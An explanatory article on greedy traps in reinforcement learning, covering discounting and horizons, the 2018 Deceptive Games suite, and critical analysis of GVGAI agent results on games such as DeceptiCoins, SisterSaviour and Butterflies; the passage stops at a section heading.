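# Greedy traps: environments where a small early reward costs an agent a larger later one

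## What a greedy trap is

A greedy trap, also called a greed trap, is an environment in which taking a small early reward makes a larger later reward unattainable. Researchers build such environments, mostly as small video games, mazes and decision trees, to test how far ahead an artificial agent considers the consequences of its actions. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) defined the trap and presented a set of games built around it and closely related traps. By the early 1990s, computer scientists were already studying the underlying idea in optimization problems where small improvements lead away from the best solution.

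### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with how to act, an agent is a program that makes decisions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the agent observes the situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. For example, it might receive 1 for collecting a coin and 0 for moving along an empty corridor. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

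The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onward. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in the usual discounted form:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same however late it comes.

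The action with the highest immediate reward can lead to a lower return. Bista's example is a drone that serves as a flying base station for mobile users and is low on battery. It can earn a high reward now by hovering over a dense cluster of users, or earn less for a while by flying off to recharge, which keeps the mission going. A controller that considers only the next reward keeps the drone hovering until it loses power.

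A horizon is a cruder way than a discount factor to limit how much the future counts. An agent with a horizon of five steps adds up the rewards from the next five steps and ignores later ones. An agent with a short horizon is called myopic. In its strictest sense, "greedy" means having a horizon of one step, though Anderson and colleagues use the word for any algorithm that considers only a limited future.

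Agents also differ in where their knowledge comes from. A planning agent has a forward model, a simulator in which it can try actions and see their results before it commits to one. A learning agent typically has no simulator and instead plays the same game many times, adjusting its policy according to the rewards it receives. Both can fall into the same trap, but for different reasons.

### The definition and its parts

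Many algorithms follow nearby increases in reward on the assumption that these will eventually lead to the highest reward. Anderson and colleagues describe how a designer can exploit this assumption in a game with an accumulating score, by using a small initial reward to draw the player into "an action that will make a later, larger reward unattainable".

A greedy trap combines a small early reward (the lure), a larger later reward, and a step that the agent cannot undo. If every step can be undone, an agent that takes the lure loses only a little time, because it can go back for the larger reward. If there is no larger reward, taking the lure is the correct choice. A game without a lure may still be very hard, but no early reward draws the agent away from the larger one. For example, the learning algorithms of the mid-2010s failed at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* largely because its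 rewards come long after the actions that earn them.

Anderson and colleagues treat delayed rewards, which arrive long after the action that earns them, as a subtype. A delayed reward creates a trap only when a smaller, more immediate reward competes with it.

*General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems*, Anderson's doctoral thesis (2020), defines a greed trap more loosely than Anderson et al. (2018), as any game mechanic or level in which pursuing short-term reward gives a sub-optimal outcome. This definition doesn't require an irreversible step, or at least lets the passing of time count as one. The 2018 definition is more useful because it distinguishes an agent that has forfeited the larger reward from one that has not reached it yet.

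### A gate and a corridor

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, but a gate then closes behind the agent, and there are no more rewards on that side. Going right gives nothing for nine steps and a reward of 5 on the tenth. Which direction is worth more depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

| How the agent judges | Left | Right | Choice |
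|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 1 step | 1 | 0 | left |
| Horizon of 9 steps | 1 | 0 | left |
| Horizon of 10 steps | 1 | 5 | right |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 | left |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 1 | 1.94 | right |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 1 | 4.57 | right |

As an agent's horizon lengthens, its choice changes abruptly. An agent that looks nine steps ahead does no better than one that looks one step ahead, because both count only zero rewards on the right and choose left.

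Discounting gradually reduces a reward's value the later it arrives. The lure arrives on the first step and keeps its full value of 1. The larger reward of 5 arrives nine steps later, so its discounted value is 5γ⁹. The agent prefers right only if 5γ⁹ > 1, which requires γ to be above roughly 0.836. Moving the larger reward to the hundredth step raises this threshold to about 0.984. Keeping it on the tenth step but increasing it to 50 lowers the threshold to about 0.65.

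So far the agent has known what lies at the end of the corridor, but a learning agent has to find out. Suppose each step offers two actions, one that leads on towards the reward of 5 and one that ends the attempt. An agent that picks at random completes the ten-step sequence with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about once in 1,024 tries, and collects the lure on about half of its tries. On average it takes the lure 512 times before it first sees the larger reward, and after 1,000 tries there is still a 38 percent chance that it has never seen it.

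Turning right is actually the worse choice for an agent that will keep acting at random. It then needs nine more correct actions, which it will manage on average once in 512 attempts, so turning right is worth 5/512, or about 0.01, compared with 1 for turning left. If the agent takes the correct action with probability q at each of those nine steps, right is better only when 5q⁹ > 1. This is the same inequality as before, so q must exceed about 0.836. Even an agent that does not discount does better on the left if it goes wrong on more than about one step in six. This matters in practice because learning agents commonly take some of their actions at random to explore.

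### Four reasons for going left

An observer who sees only that an agent went left cannot tell why. There are at least four possible reasons, and they require different remedies.

A planning agent may not look far enough ahead. It has an exact simulator of the corridor but stops simulating after nine steps. Searching one step further would fix the problem.

A learning agent may never find the larger reward. Until it does, nothing in its experience distinguishes the right-hand corridor from a dead end, so a longer horizon or a higher discount factor won't help. The agent has to explore more, or explore more systematically.

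An agent that does find the reward of 5 can still fail to credit it to the right action. The agent took ten actions before the reward, and the decisive one, the turn at the junction, was the furthest from it in time. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which earlier actions earned a reward, and this becomes harder for learning algorithms as the delay grows.

Finally, the agent may discount future rewards so steeply that taking the lure is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.8, the corridor is worth 0.67, so even an agent with perfect foresight and flawless play should turn left. There is no deception, because the agent has made no mistake. Its designers may still dislike the result, especially if they measure success by total score, as Anderson and colleagues do, but then the fault lies in the discount factor they gave it.

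Simple changes to the environment can help tell these cases apart. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 makes the steep discounter go right, because 50 × 0.8⁹ is about 6.7. The agent with a nine-step horizon still counts the prize as zero and goes left. Leading a learning agent down the corridor a few times helps if it was struggling to find the reward. If it keeps turning left after that, the problem is more likely to be credit assignment.

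### Why full information is not enough

Anderson and colleagues use "deception" without its usual implication of a lie or concealment. They restricted themselves to games in which the player has full access to the current state and, through the forward model, to the rules. The coins are real, and an agent that runs the simulator far enough will see the gate close. A learning agent starts without the rules, but every reward it receives is also genuine. Agents are misled by their own habit of judging actions by near-term reward. Anderson and colleagues add in a footnote that talk of a game tricking its player is shorthand, since the intentions are the designer's.

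A greedy trap can also be described in terms of search. A heuristic is a quick estimate of how far a position is from the goal, and search theorists call it inadmissible if it can overestimate that distance. An agent that steers by reward uses reward as its heuristic. In the gate example, the corridor has no reward, so it looks far from the best outcome even though it is the only way there.

An agent with unlimited computing power could not fall into a greedy trap, because it would rate every possible sequence of actions by its expected outcome and pick the best. (With a discount factor of 0.8 it would still turn left, but left would then be the correct choice.) For the gate, this means checking only 1,024 sequences. The 2018 games allow six actions at each step, which makes about 60 million sequences of ten steps. For 1,500 steps, the length of one of those games, the number of sequences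 has 1,168 digits. Every practical agent therefore takes shortcuts, such as searching only to a certain depth, sampling some of the possible futures, or applying a rule that worked before.

### Does every shortcut open a trap?

Anderson and colleagues argue that it does, based on a theorem from *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997). The theorem covers algorithms that search a finite set of candidate solutions by evaluating them one by one, using the scores seen so far to choose the next. Any two such algorithms perform identically on average over all possible assignments of scores to candidates. If every assignment is equally likely, the scores already seen carry no information about the rest, so no method of choosing the next candidate does better than choosing at random. An algorithm that beats random search on one class of problems must therefore do worse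 than random search, on average, on the remaining problems.

On this view, a shortcut relies on an assumption about what sort of problem the agent will meet. It works where the assumption holds, but somebody who knows the assumption can build an environment where it fails. Anderson and colleagues conclude that as an agent becomes more sophisticated and better at exploiting the typical properties of its environment, it becomes more susceptible to specific deceptions aimed at those properties.

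This is plausible as a claim about specific deceptions, but it does not show that more capable agents are more easily caught overall, and the theorem cannot show that either. The theorem averages over all possible problems, and almost all of those are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a computer could compress fewer than one in 500 random strings of bits by ten bits or more. Real data compress well, and the paper argues that they share enough simple structure for one general learner to do well across many fields. The paper is about supervised learning (predicting labels from examples), but the counting applies to any table of values. An able agent's successes may be offset entirely by failures on patternless problems that nobody would ever set it.

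Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, similarly treats the uniform average in his own result as a tool for proving things, not as a picture of the world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets. He also warns that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not establish which algorithm to use on them. The theorem does not support a general ranking of algorithms in either direction.

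Among gates like the one in the example, with the larger reward at any distance, an agent with a horizon of twenty steps escapes every gate that an agent with a horizon of nine escapes, plus gates with eleven more corridor lengths. A longer horizon therefore has no disadvantage within this family. In other environments, it can be a disadvantage when computing time is limited. With two actions to choose from at each step, a budget of 1,024 simulated sequences covers every ten-step sequence but only one in 1,024 of the twenty-step ones. The agent that looks twice as far ahead must leave almost all of its sequences unexamined, and a designer can place the larger reward in one of those.

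The theorem also fits game-playing agents imperfectly. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods such as branch and bound, which use the cost of partial solutions. A planning agent uses roughly that sort of information when it tracks how its score changes partway through a simulated sequence.

The 2018 games give mixed evidence for the idea that general ability makes an agent generally vulnerable to deception. Several programs that usually did well in the regular competition ranked lower on these games, which the authors take as support. But plain depth-first search, one of the simplest planners, came last of 36 agents, and none of its runs met the authors' standard for undeceived play. Anderson reports, from informal observation, that people fall for some of these games and then quickly learn to avoid the mistake, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea.

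### Deception without a clock, and two other traps

The older notion of a deceptive problem comes from genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of bit strings, copies the ones that score well, and mutates and recombines them. In the standard account, it succeeds by combining short fragments that do well on average. A problem is deceptive when combining those fragments leads toward the wrong string. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, note that in a fully deceptive problem with one best string, the search is drawn to the best string with every bit flipped.

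*A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* gives a four-bit example in which 1111 scores 4 and 0000 scores 3. In the usual version of this function, strings with one, two and three 1s score 2, 1 and 0. Strings with a 0 in any given position then average 1.5, and strings with a 1 there average 1.125, so 0 looks better at every position when each bit is judged separately. This clearly resembles a greedy trap, but it has no sequence of events and no gate, and nothing prevents the algorithm from starting again.

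Anderson and colleagues cite a claim from this literature that the only hard optimization problems are the deceptive ones. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, had argued against concentrating on deception. They examined functions on which a genetic algorithm did worse than simple hill-climbing, including some that researchers had expected to be easy, and found several independent sources of difficulty. Likewise, an agent's failure in a long game is not in itself a sign of a greedy trap.

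*Deceptive Games* describes two other traps besides the greedy one. One of them, the smoothness trap, exploits the assumption that good solutions lie close to other good solutions by hiding the best one among many bad ones. Anderson illustrates this with a gap in a *Super Mario* level. A person jumps over it, but an agent that tests its options with random moves falls in nearly every time and concludes that the way forward is deadly. The smoothness trap exposes sparse sampling of possible futures, whereas a greedy trap exposes a short horizon.

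A generality trap exploits rules that an agent has formed from experience. The environment rewards an action so regularly that always taking it looks like a sound rule, but punishes it in a few critical cases. For example, each mouthful of food might earn points until the player overeats and dies. An agent that greedily evaluates each mouthful may escape the trap because it doesn't rely on a general rule.

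## DeceptiCoins: a path that closes behind the agent

*DeceptiCoins* is a small video game version of the gate and the corridor. The player starts between two paths, one with gold coins close by and the other with more coins further along. Once the player takes either path, a wall closes behind it. This was the first game Anderson designed for the deceptive suite, and it is the suite's most straightforward greedy trap.

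The first agents to play DeceptiCoins were programs from an existing competition. The competition's rules shaped how these programs search and what they aim for, so those rules matter when interpreting the results.

### The test bed

The General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI) runs simple two-dimensional arcade games that other programs can play. It is used in a competition where entrants submit an agent without knowing which games it will face, so they cannot tailor the agent to one game as they could in a single-game contest.

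Perez-Liebana's *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework* describes how designers write the games in the Video Game Description Language, a plain-text format that Tom Schaul first developed. One file lists the objects, the effects of collisions between them, the conditions that end the game, and a key that matches objects to text characters. A second file draws a level as a grid of those characters. Collisions also set the score. In a version of *Space Invaders*, the line `alien sam > killSprite scoreChange=2` removes an alien when the player's missile hits it and adds 2 points. A researcher can change a game or a level within minutes and run the same agents on the new version.

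The agents never see these files. At each step a planning agent receives the positions of the visible objects, the score, the time and a list of at most six available actions: the four directions, an all-purpose "use" action, and doing nothing. The agent also gets a forward model with two functions, one to copy the current state and one to advance a state by a single action. It has to work out the rules by trying actions in this model. If a game has random elements, each simulated step gives only one of the possible outcomes.

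An agent has 40 milliseconds to choose each action. If it takes between 40 and 50, its character does nothing on that step, and if it takes longer than 50, the framework disqualifies it. With six actions, trying every sequence of up to five moves requires 9,330 simulated steps, which leaves 4.3 microseconds for each. Going one move deeper requires 55,986 steps. Agents can look much further ahead by noticing when two sequences lead to the same position, as "left, up" and "up, left" usually do in an open room.

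### Three levels with different standards

Each coin is worth 1 point, and so is the exit. On level 1 both paths lead to an exit, so an agent that takes the nearby coins can still win, but with a lower score than on the other path. It loses only if it runs out of time.

For each level in the suite, Anderson and colleagues defined a "rational path", the play they counted as escaping the deception. On level 1, this path lies to the right of the starting position and has the greatest total reward.

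Level 2 adds two piranhas that chase the player and end the game on contact. In Anderson's intended solution, the player draws both down one path and then leaves by the other. The rational path reaches the exit with at least 5 points.

Level 3 has a simple path to the exit and a risky one with many coins. If the agent takes too many coins, piranhas close off the way to the exit and the agent loses. The rational path reaches the exit with at least 10 points.

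Only level 1 is a pure greedy trap. On level 2, an agent can choose the better path and still fail because a piranha catches it. On level 3, an agent fails if it collects too many coins or if it ignores them and heads straight for the exit. Anderson's thesis lists *DeceptiCoins* as both a greed trap and a generality trap, without explanation. Level 3 is probably the reason, since collecting coins is a good rule there until the agent has collected too many.

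### The 2018 experiments

Anderson and colleagues tested 36 agents from the GVGAI competitions, chosen for their past rankings and the variety of their algorithms. Each agent played each of the suite's 11 levels ten times, and the researchers replaced any run in which the framework disqualified the agent. They then ran a second set of experiments on 25 of the agents to compare types of algorithm, and reported those results out of 20 runs per level.

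| Level | Rational path | Rational runs, 36 agents | Rational runs, 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the path with the most reward | 116 of 360 (32%) | 192 of 500 (38%) |
| 2 | Reach the exit with at least 5 points | 79 of 360 (22%) | 95 of 500 (19%) |
| 3 | Reach the exit with at least 10 points | 138 of 360 (38%) | 206 of 500 (41%) |

It is unclear how the two sets of results relate. Anderson and colleagues write that they ran the selected agents "an additional 10 times", which suggests that the figures out of 20 include the original ten runs. The *DeceptiCoins* figures are compatible with that, but the figures for *Invest*, another game in the suite, are not. On *Invest*, the agent IceLab has 10 rational runs out of 10 in the first table and 2 out of 20 in the second. SJA86 goes from 0 out of 10 to 16 out of 20, which ten more runs could not produce. Three other agents also have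 conflicting figures for *Invest*, and the paper doesn't explain why. The second table therefore can't safely be treated as a running total or as an independent replication.

The averages don't show how differently successes were spread among the agents on the two levels. On level 1, seven of the 36 agents took the better path in all ten runs and 16 never took it. On level 2, no agent succeeded more than seven times, but 26 succeeded at least once.

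Success on one level was also a poor guide to success on another. Catlinux, which evolves sequences of moves with a genetic algorithm, never took the better path on level 1, had the best record of any agent on level 2, and was perfect on level 3. AtheneAI was perfect on level 1 and never succeeded on level 3. These reversals would be hard to explain if all three levels measured greed.

The type of algorithm mattered a lot on level 1. The six portfolio agents in the second table, which switch between several algorithms, took the better path in 100 of 120 runs, and five of them did so every time. The four agents that used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves largely by simulating random continuations, took it in 6 of 80. A random continuation rarely goes straight down a corridor, so their simulations may seldom have reached the distant coins. YoloBot, one of the portfolio agents, switches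 to a systematic breadth-first search when a game has no randomness. But systematic search alone was not enough, since the plain depth-first and iterative-deepening agents never took the better path.

### How the ranking differed from the competition's

No agent solved every game. IceLab came first, with at least one rational run on 8 of the 11 levels, although its best placing in the official competition had been tenth. MH2015, which had also never placed higher than tenth, came third. Several regular top-five finishers did worse than usual, including adrienctx, which came ninth, and maastCTS2, which came fifteenth. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a designer can change agents' relative performance by choosing the games.

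This is certainly true, but it doesn't require deception. Uneven records across games were normal before anybody designed games to produce them. In *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2016) ran 23 agents on 49 ordinary GVGAI games and sorted the games into groups. Even the agent that won most often overall was the best player in only about a third of the games in each group, and there were four games that no agent ever won.

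The official competition ranks agents on each game by wins and uses average score only to break ties. It then awards points by rank, from 25 for first place to 1 for tenth. People who built agents for this contest therefore had more reason to make them reach exits than collect every coin. On level 1 of *DeceptiCoins*, an agent that takes the lure and leaves gets the same win as one that takes the better path.

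The 2018 ranking instead counts the levels on which an agent had at least one rational run, so one success in ten attempts is worth as much as ten. MH2015 came third with 31 rational runs out of 110, while YBCriber, which had won an official contest in 2015, came eighth with 55.

The order changes when the agents are ranked by total rational runs. IceLab is still first, with 64, but YoloBot and YBCriber tie for second with 55, and Return42 follows with 51. Those last three had all won official contests, and YoloBot had won three. MH2015 falls to nineteenth. Some champions still do badly, including maastCTS2, which drops to a tie for twenty-second. By this ranking, the suite is much weaker evidence that deceptive games particularly hurt agents that do well in ordinary competition.

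### Greedy Search takes the better path

An agent called Greedy Search took the better path on level 1 in all 10 runs in the first table and all 20 in the second, which is an awkward result for a test of greed. It never met the standard on level 2 or level 3.

Anderson and colleagues don't comment on this result. They classify the agent as a tree search but don't describe how it works, and it is not among the 23 agents whose algorithms Bontrager and colleagues listed in 2016. Anderson and colleagues' paper includes a picture of level 1 but not the text file that defines it. The result has no established explanation, but at least two are possible.

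First, the agent's name is misleading. "Greedy best-first search" is a standard term for an algorithm that always explores the most promising position it has found so far. It is greedy about which position to examine next, but it can follow one line of play a long way, so it might find the distant coins on a small level.

The second is that the agent tends to go right. If no coin is close enough for an agent's search to reach, all its options look equally good. An agent that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, and whose list begins with "right", would get a perfect record on level 1 without comparing the paths.

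Level 1 cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it offers a single choice between two directions and the better one is always on the same side. Repeating the run doesn't help much. If neither the game nor the agent involves any randomness, the runs differ only slightly in timing, so ten successes out of ten carry about as much information as one.

The same problem affects the failures, because the tables record only whether a run met the standard. They don't distinguish an agent that took the small early reward from one that wandered until time ran out, so some of the 244 failures on level 1 may have had nothing to do with greed.

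A few extra levels would have settled much of this. An agent that compares the two paths should switch sides when the designer swaps them, and one that fails because of the lure should succeed once the designer removes the nearby coins. Both changes would have taken minutes, since a level is only a grid of characters, but Anderson and colleagues report no such controls. Without them, the level 1 figures show how often agents went right, but not how often they did so because they had looked ahead.

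### A learning agent on larger levels

The agents in the 2018 paper planned with a forward model. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an agent that learns from repeated play would fall into the same traps. The agent learned with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network both to give a probability for each action (the "actor") and to estimate the return the agent can expect from its current position (the "critic").

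In A2C, learning depends on the difference between what the critic expected and what happened. With updates every five steps, the setting in this study, the calculation is:

A = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅ + γ⁵V(new) − V(old)

Here V(old) is the critic's estimate before the five steps and V(new) is its estimate after them. If A, the advantage, is positive, things went better than expected and the algorithm makes the first of those actions more likely. A coin ten steps away isn't among the five rewards, so it can influence the turn at the junction only through V(new), once the critic has learned to expect the coin from positions along the way. The critic can learn that only from attempts that get far enough.

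Bontrager and colleagues trained A2C on four of the deceptive games, using screen images as input and the algorithm's standard settings. They trained five agents per level, each from a different random starting point. In early trials of 20 million frames, agents had usually stopped improving within two million, so the researchers set training at five million frames. They ran each algorithm about 150 times per level and watched videos of the games. For comparison, they tested six planning agents: three from the framework (aStar, greedySearch and sampleMCTS) and three from past competitions (NovelTS, Return42 and YBCriber).

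Their three levels of *DeceptiCoins* differ from the 2018 levels. Each is a larger version of the same choice between two paths, so the scores show how agents perform as the better path gets longer.

| Agent | Small level | Medium level | Large level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 5.0 | 3.79 | 2.0 |
| aStar | 3.36 | 3.54 | 1.33 |
| greedySearch | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.23 |
| sampleMCTS | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.99 |
| NovelTS | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
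| Return42 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| YBCriber | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

On the small level, A2C quickly learned to take the better path. On the medium level, learning this took several times as long, and the average score of 3.79 suggests that A2C didn't always take it. If every run ended with either 2 or 4 points, it took the better path about nine times in ten. On the large level, it settled on the easy path, which is worth 2 points.

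The agent's score on the large level dropped sharply early in training. From the videos, Bontrager and colleagues concluded that it had learned that coins were valuable and was trying to collect them all, but had not learned that the easy coin would trap it on the left. At the start of the game, it moved back and forth between the paths. An untrained agent moving randomly does better because it starts next to the easy path and is likely to stumble into it.

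If greedySearch is the same program as Greedy Search, its perfect result on the small level did not carry over to larger versions of the same choice. On the large level it averaged 1.23, less than the easy path is worth, so in some runs it must have failed to complete even that path. This is evidence against a general ability to look ahead. The scores are still consistent with a search that can cover a small level but not a larger one, and they don't rule out a tendency to go right.

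### One choice spread over many moves

Bontrager and colleagues call the weakness that *DeceptiCoins* exposes a "lack of hierarchical understanding". A person treats the two paths as a single decision and compares what each offers. The agent can only choose one move at a time, and it must make many moves before its choice of path is rewarded. If it could choose a whole path as one action, it would have only two options to compare.

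As a remedy, they suggest treating the trip from one point to another as a single action, an approach some GVGAI agents had already tried.

This account explains why the larger levels were harder, but the study did not test whether an agent that chooses whole paths would solve the problem. A2C's scores would look the same if the agent had settled on the easy path before reaching the coins on the right often enough to learn their value. In that case, better exploration might be enough, even for an agent that chooses one move at a time.

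YBCriber also did well here without choosing whole paths, scoring 4.0 on both the medium and the large level. Perez-Liebana lists its method as iterative widening, a search that discards positions containing nothing new, combined with a way of avoiding danger. It still plans one move at a time, but it spends less of its 40 milliseconds on positions that resemble ones it has already examined. YBCriber had a forward model and A2C did not, so comparing them cannot show what A2C itself lacked.

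Both studies are now dated. The planning agents came from competitions of the mid-2010s, and A2C was a standard baseline that the researchers deliberately left untuned. Even in 2019, Bontrager and colleagues wrote that newer versions of deep reinforcement learning might be able to solve these games. The scores show how particular algorithms failed, but they are not evidence about what current agents can do.

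*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) adapts the framework to test language models on 118 games. The software converts each game's rules and current state into text, and the model chooses each action from the information for that step. The planning agents of 2018 instead had a simulator to experiment in and no access to the written rules.

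## SisterSaviour, Butterflies and an early exit

In *DeceptiCoins*, the lure is closer than the larger reward. Three other games in the 2018 suite work differently. *SisterSaviour* gives a larger reward for killing a hostage than for rescuing one, while *Butterflies* and one level of *WaferThinMints* let the player win early with a low score. The GVGAI competition ranks winning above scoring, so for these early wins it is important to know what the agents were trying to maximise.

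### SisterSaviour: two points now or a scorpion later

The level contains three hostages and a scorpion that chases the player. Attacking a hostage kills it and earns 2 points, while moving onto its square rescues it and earns 1. Rescuing all three lets the player defeat the scorpion, which wins the game and earns far more than the hostages do, but killing even one makes this impossible.

Anderson and colleagues give the scorpion's value as 14 points, but Anderson's thesis gives 17. The rational path requires a score of 20. Three rescues and the scorpion add up to 20 if the scorpion is worth 17, but only to 17 if it is worth 14. Some runs met the standard, so the agents probably played a version where the scorpion was worth 17.

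Killing all three hostages earns 6 points and rescuing them earns 3, so looking slightly further ahead makes killing more attractive. Killing leads by 1 point if the agent's horizon covers one hostage and by 3 points if it covers all three. Rescue becomes the better choice only when the horizon includes the scorpion's defeat. Discounting is less of an obstacle than a short horizon. If we ignore the time spent among the hostages, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should prefer rescue even if it defeats the scorpion 170 steps later.

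Only the first killing is a mistake. After that, the player can no longer hurt the scorpion, so it is correct to kill the other two hostages for 2 points each instead of 1.

Anderson took the idea from *BioShock*, a commercial game that presents players with similar moral dilemmas. In *SisterSaviour* the dilemma exists only for human onlookers, because the agents have no information identifying an object as a hostage.

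In the main experiment, four of the 36 agents reached 20 points, in 14 of 360 runs (4 percent). In the experiment with 25 agents, six reached 20 points, in 32 of 500 runs (6 percent). Most of those six had done badly on the first level of *DeceptiCoins*.

| Agent | Type | *SisterSaviour*, of 20 | *DeceptiCoins* level 1, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovTea | Tree search | 12 | 8 |
| mrtndwrd | Monte Carlo tree search with A* path-finding | 9 | 0 |
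| Return42 | Portfolio | 4 | 20 |
| IterativeDeepening | Iterative deepening | 3 | 0 |
| DFS | Depth-first search | 3 | 0 |
| muzzle | Genetic algorithm | 1 | 12 |

Several forms of tree search did best. The five genetic algorithms succeeded once in 100 combined runs. The six portfolio agents, which had done very well on the first level of *DeceptiCoins*, succeeded in 4 of 120 runs here. Both levels fit the definition of a greedy trap, but mostly different agents failed them, so susceptibility to greedy traps doesn't seem to be a single trait.

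As with *DeceptiCoins*, the published counts don't show why a run failed. Some agents may have killed a hostage for the extra point, and the scorpion may have caught others during a rescue.

### An explorer that ignores the lure

Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing*, returned to *SisterSaviour* with OLETS, a tree search that had won the first GVGAI competition. On its own, OLETS won 1 of 150 runs, and the framework's five other sample agents won none. The researchers then combined two copies of OLETS in one agent, one seeking wins and points and the other seeking places it had not visited. At each step the agent took the suggested action with the higher value. The combined agent won 59 of 150 runs.

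The researchers attribute this to the combined agent's ability to consider giving up immediate score for a harder goal. The scoring formulas in Anderson's thesis suggest a simpler explanation. The exploring copy assigns 100 to an unvisited square and ignores points, while the other copy assigns a killing the 2 points it earns. If the agent compares these values directly, it will usually choose to explore. A player rescues a hostage by stepping onto its square, so an agent looking for new squares will also rescue hostages along the way.

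On this account, the agent avoids the trap because most of the time it isn't choosing actions for points, so it never compares the lure with the scorpion. Deeper search is an unlikely explanation, because the two copies had to share the 40 milliseconds that a single copy of OLETS normally uses.

Exploration was not enough for every planner. A similar pair made from two copies of the sample Monte Carlo tree search won none of its 150 runs, and only 15 of 250 in later tests for the thesis. Pairing also led to worse results in other games. In *Plaqueattack*, which has large levels, OLETS alone won 96 percent of its runs, while the OLETS pair won 30 percent, apparently because the pair spent too long exploring.

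### Butterflies: patient or merely slow?

*Butterflies* was already in the GVGAI collection, and it prompted the work on deceptive games. The player earns 2 points for each butterfly it catches. The butterflies move at random, and any that touches a cocoon opens it, releasing more butterflies. The player wins by catching every butterfly and loses if all the cocoons open.

A player that immediately catches the butterflies wins with about 20 to 30 points, according to Anderson. One that guards a single cocoon and lets the butterflies multiply can finish with 50 to 60. The early reward here is winning, which ends the game, so the player can't go back for the higher score.

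Anderson and colleagues counted any win with more than 30 points as rational. In the main experiment, 158 of 360 runs (44 percent) met this standard, and 32 of the 36 agents met it at least once. Greedy Search ranked 33rd overall but met it in 9 of its 10 runs, while IceLab, which ranked first, met it in 2.

The contrast between Greedy Search and IceLab is fragile, because in the 25-agent experiment Greedy Search had 10 successes out of 20 and IceLab had 9. But the broader pattern doesn't depend on these two agents. In the main experiment, the ten highest-ranked agents met the standard in 24 of 100 runs, and the ten lowest-ranked met it in 49.

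The 2018 results can't show whether the lower-ranked agents waited on purpose, but an earlier study recorded how long agents took. *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents* (Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016) ran six agents 500 times each on *Butterflies*, spread over five levels. The last column below adds the results from the 25-agent experiment for the four agents that appear in both studies.

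| Agent | Wins | Average score | Average steps | Wins over 30 points in 2018, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YBCriber | 100% | 23.2 | 59 | 2 |
| Return42 | 100% | 24.6 | 74 | 5 |
| OLETS (adrienctx in 2018) | 100% | 26.1 | 171 | 7 |
| YoloBot | 95.6% | 27.8 | 528 | 12 |
| Sample genetic algorithm | 94.4% | 32.9 | 448 | – |
| Sample Monte Carlo tree search | 86.6% | 31.4 | 729 | – |

The quickest agent had the lowest average score. The four agents in both studies rank in the same order by time taken in 2016 as by success in 2018, although the program versions may differ and the 2018 runs used only the first level.

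The two sample agents had the highest scores, and they are very unlikely to have waited deliberately. One plans seven moves ahead and the other ten, and both value a position by its score plus a large bonus if the game is won. Nothing in that calculation favours putting off a win for hundreds of steps. More likely, they failed to catch the butterflies before some reached the cocoons, which gave them more butterflies to catch but made them lose some games. Their averages of 31 and 33 points are far below the 50 to 60 that guarding a cocoon can bring.

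Another result from the same study supports this. When Pérez-Liébana and colleagues replaced a quarter of the agents' actions with random ones, scores fell in the other three games but rose slightly in *Butterflies*. Clumsier play lets more cocoons open, and they point out that higher scores are possible only when fewer cocoons remain closed.

The 2018 standard therefore counts some slow play as an escape from deception. A threshold of 50 points would have been harder to pass by accident, and a record of positions would have shown whether each agent stayed near a cocoon.

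### WaferThinMints with and without an exit

The *DeceptiCoins* experiments had no level with the lure removed, but *WaferThinMints* comes close to providing one. Each mint is worth 1 point, but the tenth kills the player. One level has no exit, so the rational path is to eat nine mints and wait for time to run out. The other has an exit that wins the game immediately, so the rational path there is to eat nine mints and then leave.

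| | Without an exit | With an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Rational runs, 36 agents | 235 of 360 (65%) | 48 of 360 (13%) |
| Agents with at least one rational run | 26 | 8 |
| Rational runs, 25 agents | 337 of 500 (67%) | 83 of 500 (17%) |

In the main experiment, 21 agents were perfect on the level without an exit, but 15 of them never succeeded on the level with one. Only IceLab, YoloBot, YBCriber and adrienctx were perfect on both levels. In the 25-agent experiment, those four produced 80 of the 83 successes on the level with an exit.

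An agent that reliably eats nine mints and stops can find the mints and avoid the fatal one. If it fails when an exit is added to the level, the exit is the obvious explanation. Anderson and colleagues call this a "specific greed trap", in which agents prefer winning outright to collecting more points.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The two levels may differ in other details of layout, and the level with an exit has a slightly stricter standard, because an agent that eats nine mints but never leaves also fails. Neither difference seems likely to explain why ten of the 15 agents succeed without the exit and none succeed with it. This comparison is the suite's best evidence that a lure causes failures rather than merely being present when they happen.

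### Is taking a quick win a mistake?

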